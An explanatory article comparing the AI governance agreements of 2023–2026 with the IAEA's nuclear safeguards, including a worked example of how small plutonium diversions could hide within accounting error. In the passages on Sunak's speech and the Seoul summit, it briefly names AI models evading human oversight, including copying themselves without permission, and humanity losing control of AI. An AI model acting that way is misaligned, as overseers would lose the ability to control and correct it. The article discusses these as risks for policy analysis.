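# The international AI governance initiatives of 2023 and how they differ from nuclear institutions

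## The agreements of 2023 and the idea of an atomic agency for AI

International governance of artificial intelligence (AI) is the set of declarations, codes, treaties and institutions through which states try to manage the technology together. Much of it dates from 2023, when governments met to discuss AI in The Hague and at Bletchley Park in England. The same year, the Group of Seven (G7), a club of wealthy democracies, wrote a code of conduct for AI developers, and China and the United Nations each launched an initiative. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation in Strasbourg, worked on a treaty.

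In May 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna body that promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects nuclear material. The UN Secretary-General expressed support for the idea in June, but states have not created such an agency.

### Why states saw a cross-border problem

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and any that match or exceed them. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, such as drafting a contract, writing software and answering chemistry questions, unlike a program that only reads X-rays. A model can drop out of the frontier category without changing, because its rivals have improved.

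Only a handful of companies worked at that level in 2023. In *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023), Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, listed Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as the ones his government dealt with. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, and Google DeepMind is based in London and has an American parent company. China had its own developers. Users were all over the world. ChatGPT had been open to the public for about six months when the Turkish broadcaster TRT World described it as the fastest-growing app of all time. Some developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so people in other countries can download a copy and run it themselves.

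A government whose citizens use a foreign model therefore has little power over the company that made it. The company's home government has more, but it also has a reason to regulate lightly, since strict rules might push research and investment abroad. In a later speech, *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), Sunak added that only the developers were testing the models for safety, and that competition pushed them to build the best model fastest.

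States agreed that AI was an international issue before they agreed on its dangers. In May, the G7 leaders discussed generative AI, which produces text, images or sound, and were concerned about copyright and disinformation, according to Gulf Today's *G7 calls for responsible use of generative artificial intelligence* (2023). In a speech in October, Sunak listed risks ranging from fraud and cyber-attacks to chemical and biological weapons and, in what he called the most unlikely but extreme cases, humanity losing control of AI altogether. He admitted that governments had no shared understanding of the risks.

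### The year in order

- **15–16 February.** The Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague, where governments agreed a call to action.
- **16 February.** The United States presented its own declaration on the military use of AI at the same summit.
- **20 May.** The G7 leaders, meeting in Hiroshima, announced a working group on generative AI, the start of the "Hiroshima AI process".
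- **18 October.** China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative.
- **26 October.** The UN Secretary-General launched an advisory body on AI.
- **26 October.** Sunak announced a British AI Safety Institute, a state body to test new models.
- **30 October.** The G7 leaders issued a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI.
- **1–2 November.** Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and the United States and China both signed its declaration.
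- **Through the year.** Council of Europe negotiators worked on successive drafts of a treaty on AI and human rights.

Five of these entries fall within sixteen days. The British summit may partly explain this. Britain had announced it in June, as Inquirer's *Britain to host first global summit on artificial intelligence safety* (2023) reported, and other governments knew roughly when it would take place. The UN had its own timetable, since the Secretary-General had said in June that he would set up his advisory body after a September summit on development goals.

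Sources disagree on how many countries backed the Hague call. Reuters, in the South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* (2023), counted more than 60. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy, in *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023), counted 57, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia.

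The G7's focus also changed, and by 7 September its digital ministers (2023) were concentrating on generative AI and on foundation models, which are large models that developers adapt to many different uses. The leaders wanted more than the October code, and in *G7 Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process* (2023) they told ministers to produce a wider policy framework by the end of the year.

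### The calls for an "IAEA for AI"

On 22 May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published a short post, *Governance of superintelligence*. They used "superintelligence" to mean future AI systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people in all areas). They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations.

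OpenAI's "Governance of superintelligence" said the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence projects. The agency would have authority over any effort above a certain threshold, which might be based on capability or on compute, the processing power used to train or run a model. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, restrict how far a developer deployed a system and set the level of security around it. The post saw some hope that the idea was workable because compute and energy use could be tracked. Companies would first adopt parts of the regime voluntarily, then individual countries would implement it, and the international body would come last. The post also raised the possibility of an agreed limit on how fast frontier capability could grow each year, backed by the new organisation.

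Under the proposal, companies and open-source projects could develop systems below the threshold without licences or audits. OpenAI placed the systems of the time in this category because, it argued, their risks resembled those of other internet technologies. The agency would therefore have had nothing to inspect in May 2023, and OpenAI gave up nothing that year by asking for it, though this doesn't show that the proposal was insincere. The post also doesn't specify which countries would have to join or what would happen to one that refused inspections.

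UN Secretary-General António Guterres became the idea's most senior backer three weeks later. At a press briefing on 12 June to present a paper about online disinformation, a reporter asked him whether the UN should bring world leaders together on AI. According to the UN's transcript, *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*, Guterres replied that he "would be favourable to the idea" of an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. He admired the IAEA as a solid institution built on expert knowledge, with some regulatory functions, "even if limited". When the reporter pressed him for details, he added that only member states could create such an agency, not the UN Secretariat, the staff he leads.

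Later in the same briefing, Guterres said that in fields that move this quickly, norms set today "will probably be outdated tomorrow". He wanted governments, companies and others to keep producing soft law, meaning codes of conduct and similar norms without legal force. He reserved binding international law for a few red lines, such as a ban on weapons that can kill without human agency. This position is hard to combine with his earlier one, because an inspector needs a settled standard to inspect against, and he doubted that anyone could settle one for long.

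Sunak's support is the least certain of the three. On 3 June, The Week's *Britain mulling setting up global AI watchdog* (2023) relayed a story from The Times that Downing Street was considering a global AI authority in London, modelled on the IAEA. When he travelled to Washington days later, Wilson Center's *Sunak Meets with Biden* listed three proposals he was bringing: an AI summit, an IAEA-like watchdog, and an international research body linked to CERN, the European physics laboratory. TRT World then counted him among the supporters of such a watchdog. His speech of 12 June was vaguer. He wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation, but he did not mention the IAEA.

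On 4 July, three weeks after the speech, the MP Greg Clark asked Sunak whether the autumn summit was for like-minded countries or for all countries, including China and Russia, as at the IAEA. According to the UK Parliament transcript, Sunak answered, "We are a long way from anyone establishing an IAEA equivalent for AI." He said such things were "long into the distance" and that talking with like-minded countries was a sensible first step. The Independent's *World ‘a long way’ from alliance on AI, Sunak says* reported this less precisely, as a remark about an alliance with China and Russia, although Sunak was referring to an agency.

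By 26 October, Sunak had changed his mind about China and invited it to Bletchley. He had also found another model in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the science for governments but does not carry out inspections. He proposed a similar panel of experts for AI and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand". The British government now favoured something milder than an atomic agency for AI, while the company that supported such an agency wanted it for later and the UN Secretary-General could not create it.

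### Declarations, treaties and what happens after the signing

In a non-binding declaration, governments state intentions without taking on duties under international law. A treaty is a written agreement that is binding under international law on the states that ratify it, which means they formally accept its duties, often after a vote in parliament. Ratification usually follows signing by months or years, and a state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it is not bound by its terms.

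The American declaration on military AI is a clear example of a non-binding agreement. Steene and Jenks (2023), two lawyers and policy officials at the US defence department, go through it paragraph by paragraph in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Steene had helped to develop the declaration. The paper states that the declaration neither changes the existing legal obligations of the states that endorse it nor adds new ones. Its measures all use "should", where a treaty would normally use "shall". A government that endorsed the declaration and then ignored it might embarrass itself, but it would break no law as long as it still obeyed the laws of war, which bind it anyway.

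Governments have good reasons to choose a non-binding declaration over a treaty. The two-day Hague summit ended with an agreed text, as the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023) records, while the Council of Europe's negotiators worked all year and still had no finished treaty in December. A declaration is also easier to update, but the next government can abandon it without giving formal notice.

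A promise can be binding without anyone checking that it is kept. Verification means that someone other than the party that made the promise checks whether that party is keeping it. Enforcement means imposing consequences when a check or a complaint shows that the party has broken it. For example, a hygiene inspector verifies by looking in a restaurant's fridge, and the council enforces by closing the kitchen. Either can exist without the other. Inspectors may report to an authority that has no power to act, and a heavy fine may go unused for years because nobody inspects.

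Checks by a state's own staff do not meet the definition. The American declaration says armed forces should build AI systems that their own "relevant defense personnel" can audit, and Steene and Jenks explain that this gives outsiders no right to inspect them. An internal audit may well find faults, but it cannot reassure a rival state, which has only the first state's word for the result.

### Six design features

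These distinctions provide some of the questions that apply to any arrangement between parties, from a pact among neighbours to the nuclear system.

| Design feature | The question | An everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Who belongs? | A residents' association can quieten the flats that joined it, but not the bar across the road. |
| Legal force | Does the promise bind in law? | Two neighbours shake hands over the height of a hedge; a tenant signs a lease that a court will uphold. |
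| Object covered | What exactly do the rules apply to? | A speed limit applies to cars on the public road and leaves the farmer's private track alone. |
| Checking | Who looks, apart from the party itself? | A trading standards officer tests the grocer's scales with her own weights. |
| Consequences of a breach | What follows a broken promise? | A library stops lending to a reader who keeps its books. |
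| Revision | How do the rules change? | A sports federation rewrites its equipment rules when a new material makes the old ones pointless. |

Binding duties can make it harder to get countries to sign an agreement. The United States and China both endorsed the Hague call and the Bletchley Declaration, neither of which is binding. Reuters called the Hague call "modest". The only binding text under negotiation that year came from a European organisation to which China does not belong. Three texts are too few to prove a rule, and the nuclear treaties show that great powers do sometimes accept binding duties together. But a government drafting an AI agreement in 2023 had reason to think that each added duty might reduce the number of signatories, and it most needed the countries where companies build the models.

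## How the nuclear agency checks and enforces

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and a country cannot mine either one. Natural uranium contains less than 1% of the isotope uranium-235, so a bomb-maker has to raise that share in an enrichment plant. Plutonium forms inside a reactor, and a bomb-maker has to separate it chemically from the used fuel, a step called reprocessing. Civilian industry uses both processes to make reactor fuel, so the IAEA follows the material itself and checks that it stays in civilian use. It calls this accounting, surveillance and inspection "safeguards".

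### How the system grew, 1953 to 1997

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly in December 1953, US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that governments give some of their nuclear material to an international agency, which would distribute it for electricity, farming and medicine. The founding treaty of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), called the Statute, came into force in 1957. It let the agency check that nobody used its help for military purposes, but joining did not by itself oblige a country to let inspectors in.

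That duty came with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. The treaty left the details to separate agreements between each country and the IAEA, and in 1972 the agency published the model for them, INFCIRC/153. A country with such a "comprehensive safeguards agreement" accepts checks on all its nuclear material. According to UNIDIR (2020), the UN's disarmament research institute, the agency has the right and the obligation to verify that the country's declarations are correct and complete.

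A declaration is correct if the listed material is where the country says it is, and complete if there is no other material. For two decades inspectors concentrated on correctness, until Iraq's secret programme was discovered in 1991. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, the reform that followed began with a programme launched in 1993 and led to the model Additional Protocol of 1997, 44 years after Eisenhower's speech. This voluntary supplementary agreement gives inspectors more information and lets them visit places outside the declared facilities.

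### An unequal bargain

The NPT has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), and divides them into two classes. The five that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) must pursue disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline for them to give up their weapons. All the other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology and some assurance that their neighbours are under inspection too.

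The inspections are also unequal, because the countries that have nuclear weapons are the least obliged to accept them. The five nuclear-weapon states have voluntarily offered some of their civilian plants for safeguards. According to the agency's glossary, its planners have to consider that such a state might withdraw material without notifying anyone. No inspector checks whether the five are disarming. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty and admit inspectors only to particular facilities.

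### From a declaration to the Security Council

Safeguards begin with a country telling the agency what nuclear material it holds and where, and supplying the design of each facility, including the layout and the route that material takes through it. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report on Iran, explains that the original rule asked for design information about 180 days before a new facility received nuclear material, while the newer rule, modified Code 3.1, requires it as soon as the government decides to build. Inspectors compare the drawings with the actual building.

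The operator then keeps accounts of its nuclear material. For each set period, it adds what arrived to the opening stock, subtracts what left, and compares the result with a new measurement of what remains. Any difference is called "material unaccounted for". A difference can arise without theft, because no instrument is perfect and some material sticks to the inside of pipes. The country sends these accounts to the agency in Vienna, and inspectors check them against their own measurements.

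Between visits, the agency relies on seals and cameras. A seal on a container of plutonium shows whether anyone has opened it, so an inspector who finds the seal intact does not have to measure the contents again. Cameras record movements in storage halls and around reactor pools. If a camera fails or someone breaks a seal, the agency loses what it calls continuity of knowledge and has to measure again how much material is there.

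Inspectors count and weigh items, take samples, and test whether fuel matches its label. They also wipe surfaces to check for traces of uranium or plutonium that should not be there. The glossary lists the tricks they look for: false records, dummy fuel assemblies, and material borrowed from another plant for the length of a visit.

Each year the agency draws a conclusion about each country. The IAEA's figures for 2024 cover 190 states, of which 182 had comprehensive agreements. Of those 182, 137 also had the Additional Protocol. For 75 of the 137, the agency reached its "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful activities. For another 61, it concluded only that the material they had declared remained in peaceful activities. The 45 countries with comprehensive agreements but no protocol cannot receive the broader conclusion.

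War and outdated standard texts can also prevent the IAEA from drawing conclusions about a country. The EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, regretted that the IAEA had again been unable to reach the broader conclusion for Ukraine for 2025, because conditions outside Ukraine's control meant that some material could not be verified. Some countries with very little nuclear material still use an old standard text that excuses them from most reporting, and by mid-2025 the IAEA no longer drew any conclusion about them.

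When inspectors find a violation, governments take over. According to *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, inspectors report to the director general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, which makes a formal finding. The Board's 35 member states decide by vote. VCDNP (2022), a non-proliferation centre in Vienna, notes that after a finding the Statute obliges the Board to report the case to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. The Statute sets no deadline for this report.

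The Board has few penalties of its own. It can suspend the agency's technical help and ask for the return of material the agency supplied. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member. Any of its five permanent members, which are also the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states, can veto them.

### Quantities and deadlines

The agency judges how serious a loss of nuclear material is by comparing it with the significant quantity, the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is more than a finished weapon contains because it allows for losses during manufacture. The agency's glossary also estimates how long a country would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts. The last column of the table gives the detection times that the agency has traditionally aimed for.

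| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Traditional detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from pure compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from pure compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used fuel | as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
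| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times assume that a cheating country has already built the necessary plants, tested the process and assembled the other parts of the weapon. They leave out transport and final assembly. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites the agency's principle that detection time should roughly match conversion time. The two do not match well for plutonium metal, because a fully prepared country could take the metal the day after a monthly inspection and finish the weapon's plutonium parts about three weeks before the next one.

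### A plutonium plant as an example

Large plants pose a different problem. Suppose a reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, roughly what Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate. If the error in the yearly balance has a standard deviation of 1% of that amount, or 80 kg, the measured balance will be within 80 kg of the true one about two-thirds of the time.

Even an honest plant will rarely show a balance of exactly zero. It might appear to lose 50 kg one year and gain 30 kg the next. Inspectors therefore have to choose an alarm level. If they accept a false alarm in 5% of honest years, and the errors follow a normal distribution, the level lies 1.645 standard deviations above zero, at about 132 kg. A real loss of 132 kg would set off the alarm only half the time, because the measurement error is as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. To be 95% sure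 of an alarm, the true loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations higher:

(1.645 + 1.645) × 80 kg ≈ 3.3 × 80 kg = 264 kg

That is 33 significant quantities. Stealing one significant quantity, 8 kg, would raise the chance of an alarm from 5% to about 6%. The glossary term for this method of concealment is "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for).

More frequent balances make smaller losses detectable. If the plant draws up a balance every month, each one covers about 667 kg, the error shrinks to 6.7 kg and the smallest detectable loss to 22 kg, a little under three significant quantities. To detect a loss of 8 kg with the same instruments, the plant would need about 33 balances a year, or one every eleven days. This calculation ignores the error in measuring the material still inside the pipes and tanks, which affects every balance.

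A patient thief can respond by taking a little every month. If the monthly errors are independent, they partly cancel out over a year. The standard deviation of the yearly total is then 6.7 kg times the square root of 12, or about 23 kg, and inspectors can reliably detect a total loss above 76 kg. But if the errors come from one badly calibrated scale, they are in the same direction every month and don't cancel out. The yearly total is then as uncertain as before, and a loss of up to 264 kg could again go unnoticed.

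Cameras, seals and radiation detectors help because they only have to detect plutonium being moved by a route that the plant's design does not allow for, which doesn't require subtracting one large number from another. They don't measure how much material is left, so the agency needs the accounts as well.

### Iraq and North Korea

VCDNP counted six cases of non-compliance up to 2022: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Nobody can count the governments that didn't cheat because they expected inspectors to catch them, so this list probably makes the system look worse than it is. But the cases do show how the system performs when a government cheats.

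Iraq had been a party to the NPT since 1969. In the 1980s inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, the research centre near Baghdad that held its declared material, and found that material in place. Iraq was also secretly working on uranium enrichment, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha. Inspectors at the time went only where the declared material was, so they did not enter those buildings, and ordinary safeguards failed to detect the programme.

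Inspectors uncovered Iraq's nuclear weapons programme only after the country's defeat in the Gulf War, when the Security Council ordered it in April 1991 to accept far more intrusive searches. The agency's Board found Iraq in non-compliance that July, and inspectors spent the following years dismantling the programme. They had this access because Iraq had lost a war, and few countries would accept such searches in peacetime. The Additional Protocol gives the agency a milder version of those powers. In March 2003 the agency reported that it had found no evidence that Iraq had revived the programme. The United States and Britain invaded that month anyway, and their own search later confirmed the agency's finding.

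Detection was much quicker in North Korea. The country admitted inspectors in May 1992 and declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. Within months, laboratory analysis of samples indicated that it had separated plutonium several times. In February 1993 the agency asked to visit two sites that seemed to hold waste from this work, and North Korea refused. In March it announced that it would leave the NPT, which any party may do with three months' notice. The Board referred the case to the Security Council on 1 April, less than a year after the first inspection.

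In May the Council responded with a resolution that asked North Korea to reconsider. The United States then negotiated a freeze of the country's plutonium production, which IAEA inspectors monitored from 1994. That deal collapsed in 2002, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it declared that it had left the treaty. It tested its first bomb in October 2006. The Council imposed sanctions only after that test, thirteen years after the first referral, and North Korea has kept its weapons.

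### Iran up to late 2026

Iran has had a comprehensive agreement since 1974. In 2002 an opposition group revealed nuclear sites that Iran had not declared, and the Board reported the country to the Security Council in 2006. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019), resolutions between 2006 and 2010 required Iran to suspend enrichment and cooperate with the agency's investigation, but Iran did not comply with most of their provisions. The resolutions also imposed sanctions. The 2015 nuclear deal suspended them in exchange for limits on Iran's programme. The United States left the deal in 2018, and in February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and modified Code 3.1.

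Inspectors still had access to Iran's declared plants, almost daily according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, and their accounts were precise. The IAEA estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, of which it had verified 432.9 kg. The stockpile contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, which is more than ten significant quantities, although bomb-makers usually enrich further, to about 90%. The agency was less successful with undeclared material. After years of questions, it had not established the origin of uranium traces it had found at places Iran had never declared.

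On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran's failures to cooperate over those places since 2019 amounted to non-compliance. The Board put off reporting this to the Security Council, as the UK Government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2025) explains. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States followed on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. In July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. The two sides agreed new procedures in Cairo in September, but Iran declared the agreement over in November. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again.

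The Board referred Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, fifteen months after the finding. The vote was 23 to 3, with China, Russia and Niger against and 8 abstentions. The UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, defended the delay as "patience and prudence" that gave Iran more chances to cooperate. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates the finding to June 2026, but the Board made it in June 2025 and reaffirmed it a year later.

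The referral brought no new sanctions, as bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) notes, and Russia and China could veto any that others proposed. The Western powers hold that the older resolutions came back into force in 2025. Kossaify (2026), in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*, reported that China and Russia were blocking the committee that oversees these sanctions because they reject its legitimacy. Iran maintains that the legal basis for these resolutions and sanctions expired in October 2025, and repeated this in a letter of 2 December described in the Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231* (2026).

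By November 2026 the agency had not verified Iran's enriched uranium for about 17 months. It traditionally aims to verify such material monthly, and it estimates that turning a pure uranium compound into bomb parts takes one to three weeks. It did not know the exact location of a fourth enrichment plant that Iran had declared at Isfahan. Since the attacks of February 2026, inspectors had been able to work only at the Bushehr power station, according to a Western statement reported in Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. Director General Rafael Grossi proposed "incremental steps" towards normal inspections, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

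Iran says the attacks have made safe access to the bombed sites impossible, and in November it joined Russia and China in demanding guarantees against further strikes before inspections fully resume. The IAEA accepts that the situation is unprecedented but holds that no country may suspend its safeguards agreement. The four Western powers also say there is no technical or safety reason to keep inspectors out. Iran has also accused the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their strikes. Whether or not that is true, military action has twice followed IAEA findings, and other governments may now worry about what happens to the sites they declare.

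The agency knew Iran's declared stockpile in detail until the bombing, and it had publicly identified what Iran would not explain. But it could not get back into the plants once Iran refused, and the Security Council was too divided to make Iran let inspectors in.

### The 2026 review conference

The parties to the NPT meet every five years to review the treaty. The eleventh conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, attribute the deadlock largely to a sentence in the draft under which Iran can never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told them that the United States insisted on the wording and that Iran refused it. Iran also objected that a condemnation of the attacks on its facilities had been dropped.

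The long-running dispute over disarmament also continued. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear-weapon states, at odds on much else, worked together to remove specific commitments on their own arsenals from the text. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) likewise partly blames their resistance to serious talks. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the five that they were wrong to assume others would keep their side of the bargain regardless.

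The treaty remains in force and its inspections continue, since neither depends on the conference. But when the conference failed, the parties lost a chance to make the nuclear-weapon states more accountable. The final draft would have scheduled discussions of those states' national reports at the next review, due in 2031.

### The six design features

| Design feature | The nuclear system |
|---|---|
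| Membership | 191 parties to the NPT. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea says it has left. |
| Legal force | Binding treaties, with a separate safeguards agreement for each country. |
| Object covered | Nuclear material, measured in kilograms, and the facilities that handle it. |
| Checking | IAEA inspectors, with wider access where the Additional Protocol applies. |
| Consequences of a breach | A Board vote, then a report to the Security Council, where five states have a veto. |
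| Revision | Formal amendment is very slow. Most change has come through supplementary agreements. |

IAEA membership is separate from NPT membership. In the mid-2020s the agency had about 180 member states, roughly 2,500 staff and a regular budget of a little over €400 million a year. More than a third of the budget went to safeguards, a small sum for checking nuclear material in 190 states. More money would pay for more frequent inspections, but it would not have given inspectors access to the plants in Iran or North Korea.

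The NPT and the IAEA Statute are hard to amend. An amendment to the NPT needs approval from a majority of its parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party that sits on the IAEA's Board, and none has ever passed. A 1999 amendment to the IAEA Statute that would enlarge the Board was still not in force 25 years later. The Board can add substances to the Statute's list of nuclear materials, but under the model agreement an addition binds a country only once that country accepts it. The agency monitors neptunium and americium under a separate scheme.

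Governments have moved faster when they wrote new agreements instead of amending old ones, as with the 1986 convention on reporting nuclear accidents. The Additional Protocol also left existing agreements unchanged, but this made the agency's new powers optional. Twenty-seven years after the Board adopted the model protocol, 45 of the 182 countries with comprehensive agreements still had no protocol in force.

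## The Bletchley Declaration and the summits that followed

The AI Safety Summit met on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, north of London. About 150 people took part, from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups. On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding statement on the risks of frontier AI. Governments have since held three more summits, and Switzerland will host the fifth in 2027.

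### What the governments promised

In many sentences of the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the countries "affirm", "recognise", "welcome" or "note" something, without committing to any action. The strongest verb is "resolve", which occurs four times. They resolve to work together, to intensify their cooperation on frontier risks, to support a network of scientific research and to sustain a global dialogue, all of which a government could do by sending officials to meetings.

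The countries also left themselves free not to act. They would "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks, and each government decides for itself when action is appropriate. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur five times in total. The governments "encourage" developers to be open about their plans to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. They say frontier developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety but impose no duty on them. The only date in the text is in its last sentence, where the countries look forward to meeting again in 2024.

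The countries planned to work together to identify risks of shared concern and build a common scientific understanding of them. Each country would also develop its own policies, helped by more openness from developers, better tests and more expertise inside government. The countries accepted that these policies might differ.

The declaration has no secretariat to follow it up and does not require countries to report on what they have done. It sets no threshold above which a model is too dangerous to release, and no sanction for governments or companies that ignore it.

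The Bletchley Declaration was valuable mainly because it set out a shared view of the risks. The countries agreed that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", through deliberate misuse or because people fail to control them, and they singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology. A week earlier, Sunak had said that governments had no shared understanding of the risks. Now the United States and China had endorsed the same description of them, alongside India, Brazil, Nigeria and most of the large European economies. Russia was not represented. New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024.

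### Which models count as frontier AI

The Bletchley Declaration defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The definition also includes narrow systems with harmful capabilities at that level, which might cover a program that designs toxic proteins.

The word "today's" in the declaration's definition of frontier AI is ambiguous. If it means November 2023, the definition covers every later model at least as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. By 2026, some of those models were small enough to run on a good laptop. If the threshold instead rises as the technology improves, a model can fall outside the definition without becoming any less dangerous. Neither reading gives inspectors a measurable threshold like the 8 kg of plutonium used in nuclear safeguards. This hardly mattered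 in the declaration, which had no inspectors, but it did matter when companies later made promises based on a similar definition.

### The ideas that governments postponed

Some participants wanted more than the declaration offered. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists eight topics, described as more ambitious policies, that participants agreed to revisit at later summits. Several participants expected that voluntary commitments would eventually need a basis in law. Another suggestion was to presume that a model is dangerous until its developer proves it safe, and to make it pass through "gates" before release. Participants also proposed that governments test models early in training and set standards for how often a model may fail.

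These four ideas would have supplied much of what the declaration lacked, but no later summit has turned any of them into a joint rule. On 2 November, some governments and companies did agree that states would test new models before release.

### From safety to access

| Summit | Text | Who signed | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU, with the United States and China | Catastrophic risks of frontier AI |
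| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Declaration | 10 countries and the EU, without China | Safety, innovation and inclusivity |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU, without China | The same three, with a plan for risk thresholds |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries, with China but without the United States and Britain | Access, jobs, energy use and investment |
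| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit Declaration | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, with the United States, China, Britain and Russia | Development and access |

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit. The leaders' declaration, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), listed innovation and inclusivity alongside safety as "interrelated goals". But ministers went further on safety than Bletchley had. They planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless reduced. Their two examples were a model that could help a non-state group make chemical or biological weapons and one that could evade human oversight, for instance by copying itself without permission.

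The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described the ministers' commitment as a first agreement to develop shared risk thresholds. The ministers' own wording was weaker, stating only "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) noted that China took part in the ministers' discussions but is not part of the agreement. Brazil and Ireland, which had both been at Bletchley, are also missing from the list of countries that agreed, while Mexico and New Zealand are on it.

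The statement issued in Paris nine months later did not include the proposals for thresholds. France and India chaired the meeting, which France had named the AI Action Summit, without the word "safety". The signatories praised the work of Bletchley and Seoul in one sentence, then turned to narrowing digital divides, avoiding concentrated markets, protecting workers and limiting AI's energy use. President Emmanuel Macron used the occasion to announce €109 billion of planned private investment in French AI.

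The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris statement. JD Vance, the American vice president, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. Britain, which had started the series of summits fifteen months earlier, said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity because it had not faced the technology's risks with enough urgency. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute thought the summit's emphasis on benefits put the goals of the Seoul summit in doubt.

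All the powers that had been absent returned for the New Delhi summit. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, while *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (Vikaspedia) gives a total of 91 countries and organisations. The declaration covers cheaper access to computing, worker training, scientific research and energy efficiency. It contains the word "voluntary" ten times but never mentions "safety", "risk" or "frontier".

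The governments wrote about AI risk with less urgency in New Delhi than they had at Bletchley. At Bletchley they called a deeper understanding of the potential risks "especially urgent". In New Delhi they wrote that a deeper understanding of "the potential security aspects remains important". Investment was again part of the event. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, counted more than $250 billion in promised spending on infrastructure, according to NewsX's *What Is Delhi AI Declaration*.

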